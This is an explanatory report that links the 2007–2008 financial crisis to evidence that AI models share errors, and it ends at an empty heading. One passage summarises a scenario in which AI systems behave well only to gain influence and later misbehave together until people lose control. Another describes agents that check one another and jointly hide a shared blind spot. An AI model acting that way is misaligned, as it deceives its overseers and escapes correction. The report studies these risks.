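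Khandani and Lo thought it was the funds' overlapping positions. They could not check this directly because hedge funds keep their holdings secret. Instead, they used public share prices to simulate a simple strategy of the same general kind:

position in a share = −(its return yesterday − the average return yesterday) / number of shares

If the average share rose by 1 percent yesterday, the strategy bets against a share that rose by 3 percent and buys an equal amount of one that fell by 1 percent. It makes money when these differences partly reverse. The real funds used more complicated models, but the simulated strategy also lost money that week, which suggests that the funds held similar positions.

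When one fund closes such positions in a hurry, it sells the shares it owns and buys back those it bet against. The shares it sells fall and the shares it buys rise, so every fund with similar positions loses on both sides. If those funds cut their own positions, they add to the losses. Friday's rebound fits this explanation, because prices would probably not have recovered so quickly if the shares had been bad investments. Khandani and Lo suspected that the first seller was a firm raising cash after losses in credit markets. If they were right, trouble in mortgages had spread to funds with no direct stake in them.

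The same strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, during an earlier crisis. Khandani and Lo attribute the difference partly to the growth of these funds. As funds invested more money in the same opportunities, profits shrank, and the funds borrowed more to keep their returns up.

All this evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo called their conclusions tentative. They noted that some people in the industry already knew what had happened but were not free to say. A later version, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), used portfolios built on five common ways of valuing shares and a simulation of rapid trading. It found the trouble began in July, and dated two rapid sell-offs to 1 and 6 August. It also put more emphasis on firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares. These firms seem to have pulled back starting on 8 August, which would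 have made the losses worse even for funds whose positions overlapped only partly.

A fund could not tell from its own holdings how many other funds held the same shares. Banks that lent to several funds were better placed to find out, because each could compare its clients' positions.

### Why diversification can make firms fail together

The economist Wolf Wagner and, separately, Nicholas Beale and colleagues have studied how diversification can make each bank safer but a joint failure more likely.

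Suppose there are two banks and two assets whose losses are independent. In a given year, each asset has a 90 percent chance of no loss, a 9 percent chance of losing a tenth of its value and a 1 percent chance of losing a fifth. Each bank has capital equal to 8 percent of its assets and fails if its losses exceed its capital.

If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, each fails 10 percent of the time. If both banks split their money equally between the two assets, a loss of a tenth on one asset costs each bank only 5 percent of its money, and both survive. They fail only if one asset loses a fifth or both assets lose at least a tenth.

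| | A given bank fails | Only one bank fails | Both banks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different asset | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| Both banks hold half of each asset | 2.8% | 0% | 2.8% |

Diversification makes each bank much less likely to fail but a joint failure nearly three times as likely. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see only the improvement. In this example, diversification does more harm than good if losing both banks costs more than ten times as much as losing one. That is plausible if, when only one bank fails, the other can take over its customers.

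Sihan Shu of Paulson & Co., John Paulson's hedge fund firm, told the FCIC that mortgage CDOs gained little from diversification, because the securities in them typically held loans from the same few states.

The theory explains only part of what happened in 2008. Citigroup and Merrill kept super-senior tranches mainly because they wanted to go on creating CDOs, had trouble selling the top tranches at a good price and needed little capital to hold them, rather than to diversify. Shared rules and similar business incentives can make firms alike even if none of them is trying to spread its risks.

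### What firms and supervisors could see

Citigroup had the records to add up its exposure, but its managers lacked a good overall picture. One division might create a CDO, another might buy protection against losses on the securities inside it, and a third might guarantee its top tranche. In November 2007, after Citigroup had reported large losses, supervisors noted that the size of its CDO exposure had been "surprising to many in senior management and the board".

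In the summer of 2006, Merrill's managers noticed that Citigroup, their biggest competitor, was keeping more super-senior tranches for very little return. Merrill responded by keeping more of them too. That September, a Merrill analyst warned that demand for subprime assets could disappear quickly and cause a sudden fall in earnings. Merrill did not cut back until the end of the year, when it already had too many deals in progress.

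The record leaves some doubt about how much senior people understood. ProPublica's *In Post-Crisis Report, a Weak Light on Complex Transactions* criticises the inquiry for being too timid about what Wall Street knew and when. Executives who say they were surprised also have an obvious interest in avoiding blame.

Each supervisor saw part of the system. The Federal Reserve oversaw Citigroup as a whole, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency oversaw its main bank, and the SEC oversaw its securities business. In January 2005, the Comptroller's office told Citigroup that profit growth had "taken precedence over risk management". The Fed nevertheless raised Citigroup's overall rating in 2006. The Office of Thrift Supervision supervised AIG and wrote to its board in March 2008, although Coffee said that AIG had sold its swaps without any regulator overseeing them.

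The Joint Forum, a group of banking, securities and insurance regulators from many countries, was better placed to look across firms. Its report *Credit Risk Transfer*, published on 18 March 2005, examined whether "undue concentrations of risk" were developing. It reported no evidence of hidden concentrations, but said the amount of risk transferred was extremely hard to measure. The report was more cautious than the FCIC's summary suggests. According to the FCIC, supervisors recognised that CDOs and credit default swaps could concentrate risk, but decided that Wall Street knew what it was doing.

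The Joint Forum relied on interviews with firms, its own analysis and two surveys by rating agencies. It was reassured that the specialist bond insurers had expertise and that other firms knew what business these insurers were in. It also noted that the insurers' risks were mainly "at the catastrophic or macroeconomic level". That should have worried it, because an economy-wide catastrophe would hit all the insurers at once, along with the banks that relied on their guarantees.

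The Joint Forum had less concentration to find in early 2005, because Citigroup and Merrill took on much of their super-senior risk after AIG withdrew in 2006. But it did not publish an update until April 2008. IAS Plus' *Joint Forum paper on credit risk transfer* (2008), a news summary, reports the Joint Forum's finding that a failure to understand some of these risks had contributed to the turmoil of 2007. American regulators had issued guidance on complex financial deals in January 2007, but it excluded most mortgage securities and CDOs because they were familiar and had "well-established track records".

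Investment Executive's *Concentration, settlement risk loom over credit derivatives, Fitch says* reports a survey by Fitch of positions in 2004. Insurers and financial guarantors had sold $556 billion more protection against defaults than they had bought, while banks had bought $427 billion more than they had sold. These public totals showed that insurers were taking on credit risk, but they covered all kinds of debt and did not show how much each insurer would lose if house prices fell.

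After the crisis, the G-20 group of large economies asked the IMF and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body of financial regulators, to identify the missing data. Their 2009 report, *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps*, described a lack of timely information about where the risks lay and how large they were. It also found too little information on "crowded trades", in which large firms invest in the same assets or depend on the same sources of funding. It proposed a common reporting form for the largest international firms, so that officials could add up and compare the firms' exposures.

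The IMF and FSB did not think poor statistics had caused the crisis. They acknowledged that collecting more data would cost money and that confidentiality laws restricted what supervisors could share. Part of their 2009 plan came from the G-22, a temporary group of governments formed after the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. About ten years earlier, the G-22 had recommended studying a standard form for reporting the international exposures of large financial firms other than banks, and the IMF and FSB asked officials to return to that recommendation.

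The concentration of mortgage risk was hidden from most investors, but regulators could have uncovered much of it. They could have asked the largest banks and insurers how many super-senior tranches they held or guaranteed, how much cash they might have to hand over if prices fell, and how much of their funding lenders could withdraw within a month. Regulators could have asked these questions without a reliable estimate of default correlation or a forecast of house prices. Some firms would have struggled to answer, and that would also have been a warning.

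The overlap among the hedge funds was harder to find, because their positions changed daily and fewer regulators had the right to see them. Even a full list of holdings would not have shown how quickly everyone would sell. But regulators could have estimated the damage by assuming a sale, just as Lehman's analysts had assumed a fall in house prices. According to the FCIC, regulators thought the trouble in housing would be contained. They needed to know which firms would bear the losses to judge that, but they had not collected the figures.

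## Experiments on AI models: how often different models make the same errors

Nobody could observe how often subprime securities would fail together until house prices fell. Shared errors among AI models are much easier to study, because researchers can give many models the same questions and count the mistakes they have in common. They have done this with exam questions, forecasts, simulated trading and commercial products. Most of these studies found that models from different companies make the same errors far more often than they would if their errors were independent.

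These studies bear on algorithmic monoculture, in which many users rely on the same or closely similar models. Kleinberg and Raghavan set out the founding theory in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They considered firms that can rank job candidates with a shared algorithm or with their own independent judgement, and proved that sharing an algorithm can lead to worse hires overall, even if it is more accurate than any firm's own judgement. Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, but when the algorithm underrates a good candidate, all the firms overlook that person.

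*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), however, calculates the largest loss that shared advice can cause in a different model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. The paper does not settle how much harm monoculture does in other theoretical models, which depends partly on how similar the errors of real AI systems are.

### Why shared errors do not average out

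Error correlation measures how strongly two models' mistakes coincide on the same cases. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. Suppose N models estimate the same quantity and a user takes the average. Each model's error has variance σ², a measure of its typical squared size, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average combines N terms for the single models and N(N − 1) terms for the pairs:

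variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As the user adds models, the first term of the result, (1 − ρ)σ²/N, shrinks, but the second term, ρσ², stays the same.

The effective number of models is how many fully independent models would give the same benefit. An average of that many independent models has a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting this equal to the variance above gives:

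effective number of models = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten models with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent models (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68)). Even a million such models would be equivalent to only about 1.5.

| Error correlation | Three models | Ten models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
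| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last column is 1 / ρ, the same formula that gave Moody's its highest possible diversity score for a large pool of securities.

The formula covers only errors that vary from case to case. If every model overestimates every quantity by the same amount, their average does too, and this shared error doesn't affect the correlation.

### Exam questions

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared more than 350 language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It used the models' published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, which rank models by test score. One leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two of these models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent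 if they had picked wrong answers at random. The other leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

Random choice is a low standard of comparison because exam writers include wrong answers that look right, and people fall for the same ones too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent, less than the best single model at 90.5 percent. Weak models, as well as shared errors, lower the vote's accuracy.

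Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, separated the effect of models' individual weaknesses from the effect of their shared errors. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The models' majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, barely more often than the best single model, which was right 71.8 percent of the time. Kohli then simulated nine models that had the same individual weaknesses but voted independently, and their majority vote was right about 94 percent of the time.

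The errors of nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the group equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

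Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same kinds of task. This comparison favours people, because their majority view defined the right answer. If an item misled most of the 100 people, the study counted their wrong answer as correct. But even on the clearest items, where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models were worth only about 2.7 independent judges.

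Similar correlations appear when models estimate numbers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions that call for rough numerical estimates. The average error correlation between two models was 0.83. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated this figure, and methods that limit their influence gave between 0.6 and 0.7. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers varied almost independently around their average. Averaging repeated answers therefore reduces the random variation but leaves the model's consistent error on that question.

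Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies and have different designs. More accurate models may still fail together less often, because each one fails less. Suppose two models are each wrong 20 percent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.4. The formula for default correlation implies that both are wrong on 10.4 percent of questions. If two better models are each wrong 5 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.7, both are wrong on only 3.6 percent. The better pair is safer, but its second model is less useful as a check, because when one model is wrong the other is also wrong 71 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the weaker pair.

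### Copies, suppliers and training

Some users run many copies of one model and combine the answers. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested this in a simulated prediction market, where traders buy shares in the answer they think is right and the price serves as the group's forecast. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, each started with $100 and traded on 50 questions with two possible answers. The market was no more accurate than one copy working alone. It was right 67.6 percent of the time over five trials, compared with 70.2 percent for the single copy, a difference within the margin of error. Accuracy was about the same in markets with 5 to 40 copies.

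In a test of four small models from different developers, errors made by copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten copies were worth only 1.4 independent models. The correlation was below 1 because these models choose their words partly at random. Between different models the average was 0.40, so ten different models would be worth about 2.2 independent ones, which is better than ten copies but still far short of ten.

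Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity between copies to preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer. They found that the error correlation between copies rose after this stage from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68 to 78 percent, so a developer would have good reason to keep the training. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may exaggerate how much the copies' errors coincide.

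Evidence is mixed on whether using models from different suppliers reduces shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points in the larger group and 2 in the smaller, after accounting for accuracy and other features. In Kohli's study, models from the same developer were only slightly more alike than others, and the three most similar pairs all came from different developers. The study of rough guesses found no clear difference between same-supplier pairs and others. Buying from several suppliers therefore seems to provide some protection against shared errors, but much less than the number of suppliers suggests.

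### Forecasts of real events

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The companies have since replaced all three models. Each model gave a probability of "yes" for every question, and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82.

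With an average correlation of 0.77, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, although Spiro gives 1.3. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Because the models may have learned some outcomes in training, Spiro also removed the 27 percent of questions that all three had answered correctly with near-certainty. The average correlation barely changed, rising to 0.78.

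These correlations probably overstate how much the models share the same faults. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads make the same error on every toss, so their error correlation is 1 even though neither has made a mistake. Any unpredictable event likewise pushes forecasters' errors in the same direction. Spiro reports that error correlations among human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3, but this range comes from earlier research on other questions.

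Spiro also tested whether the models' bias had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's forecast from before the launch with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The community had moved towards the forecasts that the models later gave, but it had also moved towards the truth. After accounting for that, Spiro found no detectable influence from the models.

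This is weak evidence that people resist the models' bias. If the true effect were as large as the study's estimate, a study of this size would detect it only 23 percent of the time. People also had only two months to come to rely on ChatGPT. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models. Before ChatGPT's launch, the forecasters tended to overestimate the same kinds of events as the models, which suggests that the models learned some of this bias from human writing. The comparison covers only five topics, so this is tentative.

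### When every model is wrong

Models can all fail at once even when each pair's errors are only weakly correlated. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter, as they would be if their errors were independent. These rates fit two different patterns. All three models might be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, with exactly one wrong on each of the others. Or exactly two might be wrong on three quarters of the questions and none on the rest, so that the three never all fail together.

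In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) describe language models' errors with the Gaussian copula, the formula that banks used for CDOs. The models take the place of the bonds.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared a copula's predictions with actual joint failures among 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the best available in June 2026. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A copula with one shared factor predicted 2.1 percent, and a version fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3 percent. The formula was accurate for two models but became less accurate as the group grew.

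Chen compares this with the problems of using Gaussian copulas for CDOs, and suggests that every model gets some questions wrong for a common reason. If this happens on 5 percent of questions, and each model errs independently on 15 percent of the rest, the error correlation is only about 0.22, so ten models appear equivalent to more than three independent ones. But however many models are added, they will all still fail together on at least 5 percent of questions.

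The estimate is based on only 17 joint failures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong at once, so a handful of such mistakes could explain much of the gap. Chen found a similar pattern in programming, where 18 models all failed on 5 of 63 problems, but that sample is even smaller.

Models failed together more often when questions had no answer options. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models answered correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, every model failed on the same 10. With four options, at least one of many models is likely to guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures. However, five AI models graded the free answers, and they may share errors too.

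Using different models still helped somewhat. When Chen chose six models of similar accuracy, a group of three different models was right about 2.7 percentage points more often than three answers from the best single model.

### AI traders in simulated markets

Exam questions stay the same whatever the answers, but a trader's mistake moves prices, and other traders respond to the new prices. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language models acting as traders. Andrew Lo, one of the researchers, had also investigated the hedge fund losses of August 2007.

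They split each trade into two parts:

trade = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

The first part moves the price towards the asset's true value, and λ measures how strongly a model responds to the gap between the two. If the price is $100 and the true value is $120, the first part is a purchase. The remainder is the model's response to everything else, such as recent price trends or analysts' opinions. Independent remainders cancel out across many traders, but if the remainders are correlated, then by the variance formula part of the disturbance persists no matter how many traders there are.

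To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the five answers. They then estimated each model's usual response to the gap, subtracted it from the averaged answers, and compared the remainders across all 21 pairs of models.

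The remainders of more capable models were more alike. Ross and colleagues measured capability with two general rankings, one from a test of knowledge and reasoning and one from people's votes between chatbots' answers. Both rankings predicted how strongly two models' remainders were correlated, but whether the models shared a supplier did not. The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021, and averaging across any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. That implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so averaging even an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

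The result on capability is suggestive, but the 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model could affect six pairs. A weaker model may also give more erratic answers, which lowers its correlation with others without making it a useful second opinion. The remainder is not necessarily a mistake either, since a sensible trader may respond to trends and analysts. Two good models might behave alike because both use the same relevant facts.

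The finding on suppliers is weaker still. The study's list of capability scores has eight models, two from each of four suppliers. Any seven of them form 21 pairs, and only three of those pairs share a supplier, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect. Kim and colleagues compared far more pairs and found one.

Ross and colleagues then built a market for one asset. Its true value began at $100, rose to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of a single language model that received an imperfect signal of the true value. After each round the price moved according to the balance of orders:

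new price = old price + δ × (purchases − sales) / number of traders

A larger δ means that the same orders move the price further. The researchers tested three models in separate market runs, replacing more and more of the random traders with the model being tested.

Prices followed the true value more closely as the share of AI traders grew. In markets with only AI traders, the average gap between price and true value was about $1.30 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.70 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most strongly on any gap. The AI traders behaved alike, which helped because they were right. Ross and colleagues add that this similarity also made the market less stable at its worst moments.

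In the last experiment, every AI trader also read eight pieces of market commentary in each round. When the commentary was general and mixed, the AI traders still did better than random ones, and all their trades moved the price in the right direction. In the other version, all eight pieces claimed that the value signal was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. A trader that cuts a signal of $120 by 25 percent gets $90, so it sells at a price of $100 when it should buy.

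Prices became less accurate as the number of AI traders increased. With only AI traders, the average price error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of trades in the right direction fell from 100 percent to 68 percent for Gemini, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, was misled most often, perhaps because it followed the commentary's instructions more faithfully, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

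This experiment tests the effect of shared information more than that of similar models. Every trader read the same false commentary, and each market contained copies of only one model. A market of different models might have failed in the same way, and so might a market of human traders who believed the commentary. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to vary the commentary between traders or mix several models in one market. The result still shows that traders who improve prices when their information is good can do more damage than random traders when it is bad. CDO buyers who relied on the same ratings also acted on shared information that proved wrong.

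### Whether AI traders copy one another

The Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) reports a more reassuring result about a different danger, herding, in which investors ignore their own information and copy others. It repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals each received a private clue about an asset's value, saw how others had traded, and chose whether to buy, sell or wait.

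Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models. The models acted on their own information in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, versus 46 to 51 percent for people. They let the trading history override that information in at most 9 percent of decisions, versus about 20 percent for people. When they did, they traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles caused by herding.

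Traders can make the same error without copying each other. If a thousand traders use the same model and receive the same news, they may all sell at once without watching anyone else. Copying resembles contagion among banks, while relying on the same model and news resembles banks' shared exposure to the same risks. Hansen and Lee say that reliance on similar models is a relevant concern but not the focus of their work. Their experiment also gives traders separate clues, which provide a kind of independence that shared news or data would remove.

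One variation revealed a weakness the models shared. When Hansen and Lee used green for good news and red for bad, the models performed about as well as before. When they reversed the colours, the models made very few rational decisions, even though the instructions explained what each colour meant. The models lost their advantage over people because of a change that should not have mattered.

### Commercial systems and fund holdings

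*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used records from 2020 to 2022 to examine nine commercial products from firms such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Three identified emotions in faces, three recognised spoken commands and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. On all 11 test datasets, the three competing products failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For three of these datasets, the table shows the rate of joint failure expected under independence, calculated by multiplying the three products' failure rates.

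| Task and test data | Failure rates of the three products | All fail if independent | All actually failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Positive or negative text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Some of this overlap could arise because certain cases are hard for anyone. Toups and colleagues deliberately did not correct for difficulty, since cases that are hard for a machine may be easy for a person. They had no trouble labelling the faces they sampled from the joint failures.

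Improving one product rarely helped the people that all the products had failed. When a product became more accurate, only about 10 percent of its newly correct answers were on cases that both rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27 percent of its earlier errors. A buyer who sees error rates fall each year could therefore overestimate the decline in cases where all the products fail together.

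In a separate test with images of skin disease, Toups and colleagues found that the outcomes of two dermatologists were more uniform than those of the AI models. The models succeeded or failed together more on darker skin, but the dermatologists showed no such difference. All these systems are older than today's language models. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), Connor Toups said the researchers did not know specifically where companies used the commercial products, so the study could not measure the harm to actual users.

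Kim and colleagues used 20 language models' ratings of real job applications to simulate how many applicants every employer would reject. Each of 20 simulated employers interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and careful human recruiters would also agree on rejecting many of them, so the 20 percent figure does not measure how many applicants the models excluded wrongly.

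Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, compared the investments that large American fund managers report every quarter. They scored the similarity of each pair of managers' portfolios from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical proportions. The average score was 0.089 from 2013 to late 2016 and 0.100 from then until 2022. It reached 0.131 in mid-2020, during the pandemic.

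However, Meng and Chen did not observe which managers used AI. In their main comparison, they treated the last quarter of 2016 onwards as the AI period. They also found that mentions of artificial intelligence in company filings rose over the same years as portfolio similarity. Many other things changed over those years. For example, index funds and a few very large technology companies grew. The main comparison also ends in 2022, before most managers could have used chatbots like ChatGPT.

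Meng and Chen estimate that 70 percent of institutions had adopted AI, but they infer this from the growing similarity between portfolios that AI is supposed to explain. To isolate the effect of AI, they combine each manager's earlier holdings of popular shares with the rise in similarity among other managers. Both could predict similar portfolios without AI. They report several checks, including one limited to managers with no index-tracking investments, and call their evidence suggestive. Their estimate that AI makes extreme losses 18 to 54 percent larger depends on these assumptions. The holdings data show that portfolios became slightly more alike, but the evidence that AI caused this is weak.

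### Rare cases that the tests leave out

Nearly all these measurements use cases with known answers, because researchers need the answer to recognise an error, and these cases are mostly familiar. The models' most dangerous joint failure may occur in a situation that no test includes, just as the default records of the early 2000s included no national fall in house prices.

Large tests can also miss rare failures by chance. If all the models fail together on one case in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 cases has a 90 percent chance of including no such case. A researcher would need about 30,000 cases without a joint failure to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, and those cases would have to be typical of the ones the models will meet in use. Chen's 130 multiple-choice questions produced no joint failure, but the true rate could still be 3 percent.

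The measurements can also make models look more alike than they are in practice. Test designers favour questions that are difficult for models, and models are more likely to fail together on those. Firms give their models different instructions and private data, and may have people check the answers. A correlation of 0.7 on exam questions therefore cannot be used as an estimate of the correlation between two banks' lending decisions.

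A better test for rare failures is to create the unusual conditions deliberately, as Ross and colleagues did with the false commentary. With ordinary commentary, all of their AI traders' orders pushed the price in the right direction, and those results gave no sign of what the same models would do when all the commentary was wrong.

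## AI in use: warnings of shared failure, records of dependence, and limits of the comparison

Experiments can measure how often AI models fail together, but not how many banks rely on those models or what the banks use them for. Economists warned about such reliance before ChatGPT existed, and surveys now record part of it.

### Warnings from economists and regulators

In 2020, Gary Gensler, a former American regulator then teaching at MIT, and Lily Bailey argued that wide use of deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, could make financial firms react to shocks in the same way and so make markets less stable. Gensler later chaired the SEC, which in 2023 proposed rules for brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software. The rules dealt with conflicts of interest, not the risk of firms using similar models, and the SEC withdrew them in 2025, after Gensler had left.

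*Artificial Intelligence* (Danielsson, 2026), a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics, describes the mechanism more fully. Only a handful of companies can afford to build the most capable models, so most financial firms will probably run the same few models and buy data from the same few vendors. Those firms will then see the same danger at the same time and sell together, leaving nobody to buy. Models that anyone can download do little to solve this, because their developers train them on much the same data.

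Danielsson's most troubling warning is that a supervisor who uses the same model as the firms will miss what they miss, and may take their matching reports as confirmation. Supervisors are supposed to combine reports from many firms and find dangers that no single firm can see. Danielsson also describes a "wrong-way risk" in which people come to trust AI because it works well in normal times, although it is least reliable in rare crises.

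This is an argument rather than a measured result, and one of its premises is doubtful. Danielsson holds that people steady the market because they differ from one another more than models do. But in 2006 most mortgage analysts, investors and managers believed that house prices would not fall, and they did not need common software to reach that belief.

In December 2025, advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, warned that a flaw in a widely used model, or a corrupt data update, could make many institutions fail at once (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*). Traditional stress tests would not capture this well, because they follow losses through the debts that banks owe one another, and banks that have never dealt with each other can still use the same model. The advisers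 add that the problem is older than AI, since four suppliers already hold more than half of the market for financial risk software.

In a shorter policy note, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues describe a second stage, in which firms discover a flaw in an algorithm. People quickly abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, so many firms could drop the positions they had built on its advice at the same time. They also warn that firms could use AI to hide what they are doing, and compare this to AIG, whose trading partners could not see most of its exposures and rushed to close their contracts once it was in trouble.

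The advisers wanted further analysis before anyone acted on their proposals. They also thought that current rules, including the EU's AI Act, may do too little about risks to the whole system, because those rules focus on protecting individuals and shielding firms from legal liability.

In a 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board named common models and dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks of AI. In June 2026 it proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial firms, which include managing concentration in the AI supply chain, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The practices are voluntary, and Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI* notes that the board does not intend them as an international standard. A more basic weakness is that a firm can manage its own dependence on a supplier but cannot see how many of its rivals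 depend on the same one.

The newest warning comes from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system. In the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the committee wrote that AI was deepening the links between firms "through common technologies and providers". It added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), whether alone or in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's view that agents reacting to similar information could speed up withdrawals and sales even if each one worked as intended. The committee thought the most important financial functions still made limited use of agents.

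British politicians disagree about whether the authorities are doing enough about AI risks in finance. Maddock-Jones reports in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets* that a committee of MPs accused all three bodies of exposing the public and the financial system to "potentially serious harm". The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* points to a group of public and private bodies whose work includes studying dependence on outside model suppliers. Meanwhile, the government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) calls for "rapidly scaled AI across the entire sector".

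These warnings came from credible people and reached officials able to act. It is too early to call them ignored, because officials have begun to respond and none of the warnings gives a date, or a level of dependence at which the danger becomes serious.

### A related warning from AI safety

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a more extreme version in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In his scenario, society comes to depend on many automated systems, some of which have learned to behave well only because good behaviour brings them influence. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster then makes a few of them misbehave. Their misbehaviour worsens the disturbance, which causes more systems to misbehave, until people can no longer regain control. He called this a "correlated automation failure".

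The warnings from finance are mostly about honest mistakes, whereas Christiano warns about systems with goals of their own, for which years of good behaviour would be no evidence of safety. His essay describes a possible future and offers no measurements, and no regulator is responsible for responding to it. However, the Bank of England has raised a related concern in its remark about controlling groups of agents.

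The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, listed "single points of failure" among the risks of AI in its January 2025 edition. If many organisations rely on a few models, one flaw can disrupt them all. The report has also cited work on groups of AI agents by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* explains why such a failure would be hard to notice. If several agents check one another's work and share a blind spot, they all confidently give the same wrong answer, and the person in charge sees a successful check. The same can happen when a company uses one language model to grade another. The institute advises treating unanimous agreement on an unusual case as a reason to review the case again.

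That advice is sensible, but agreement among models still has some value. In Kohli's experiment, the models' unanimous answers were wrong about a third as often as the best single model's.

### What the surveys record

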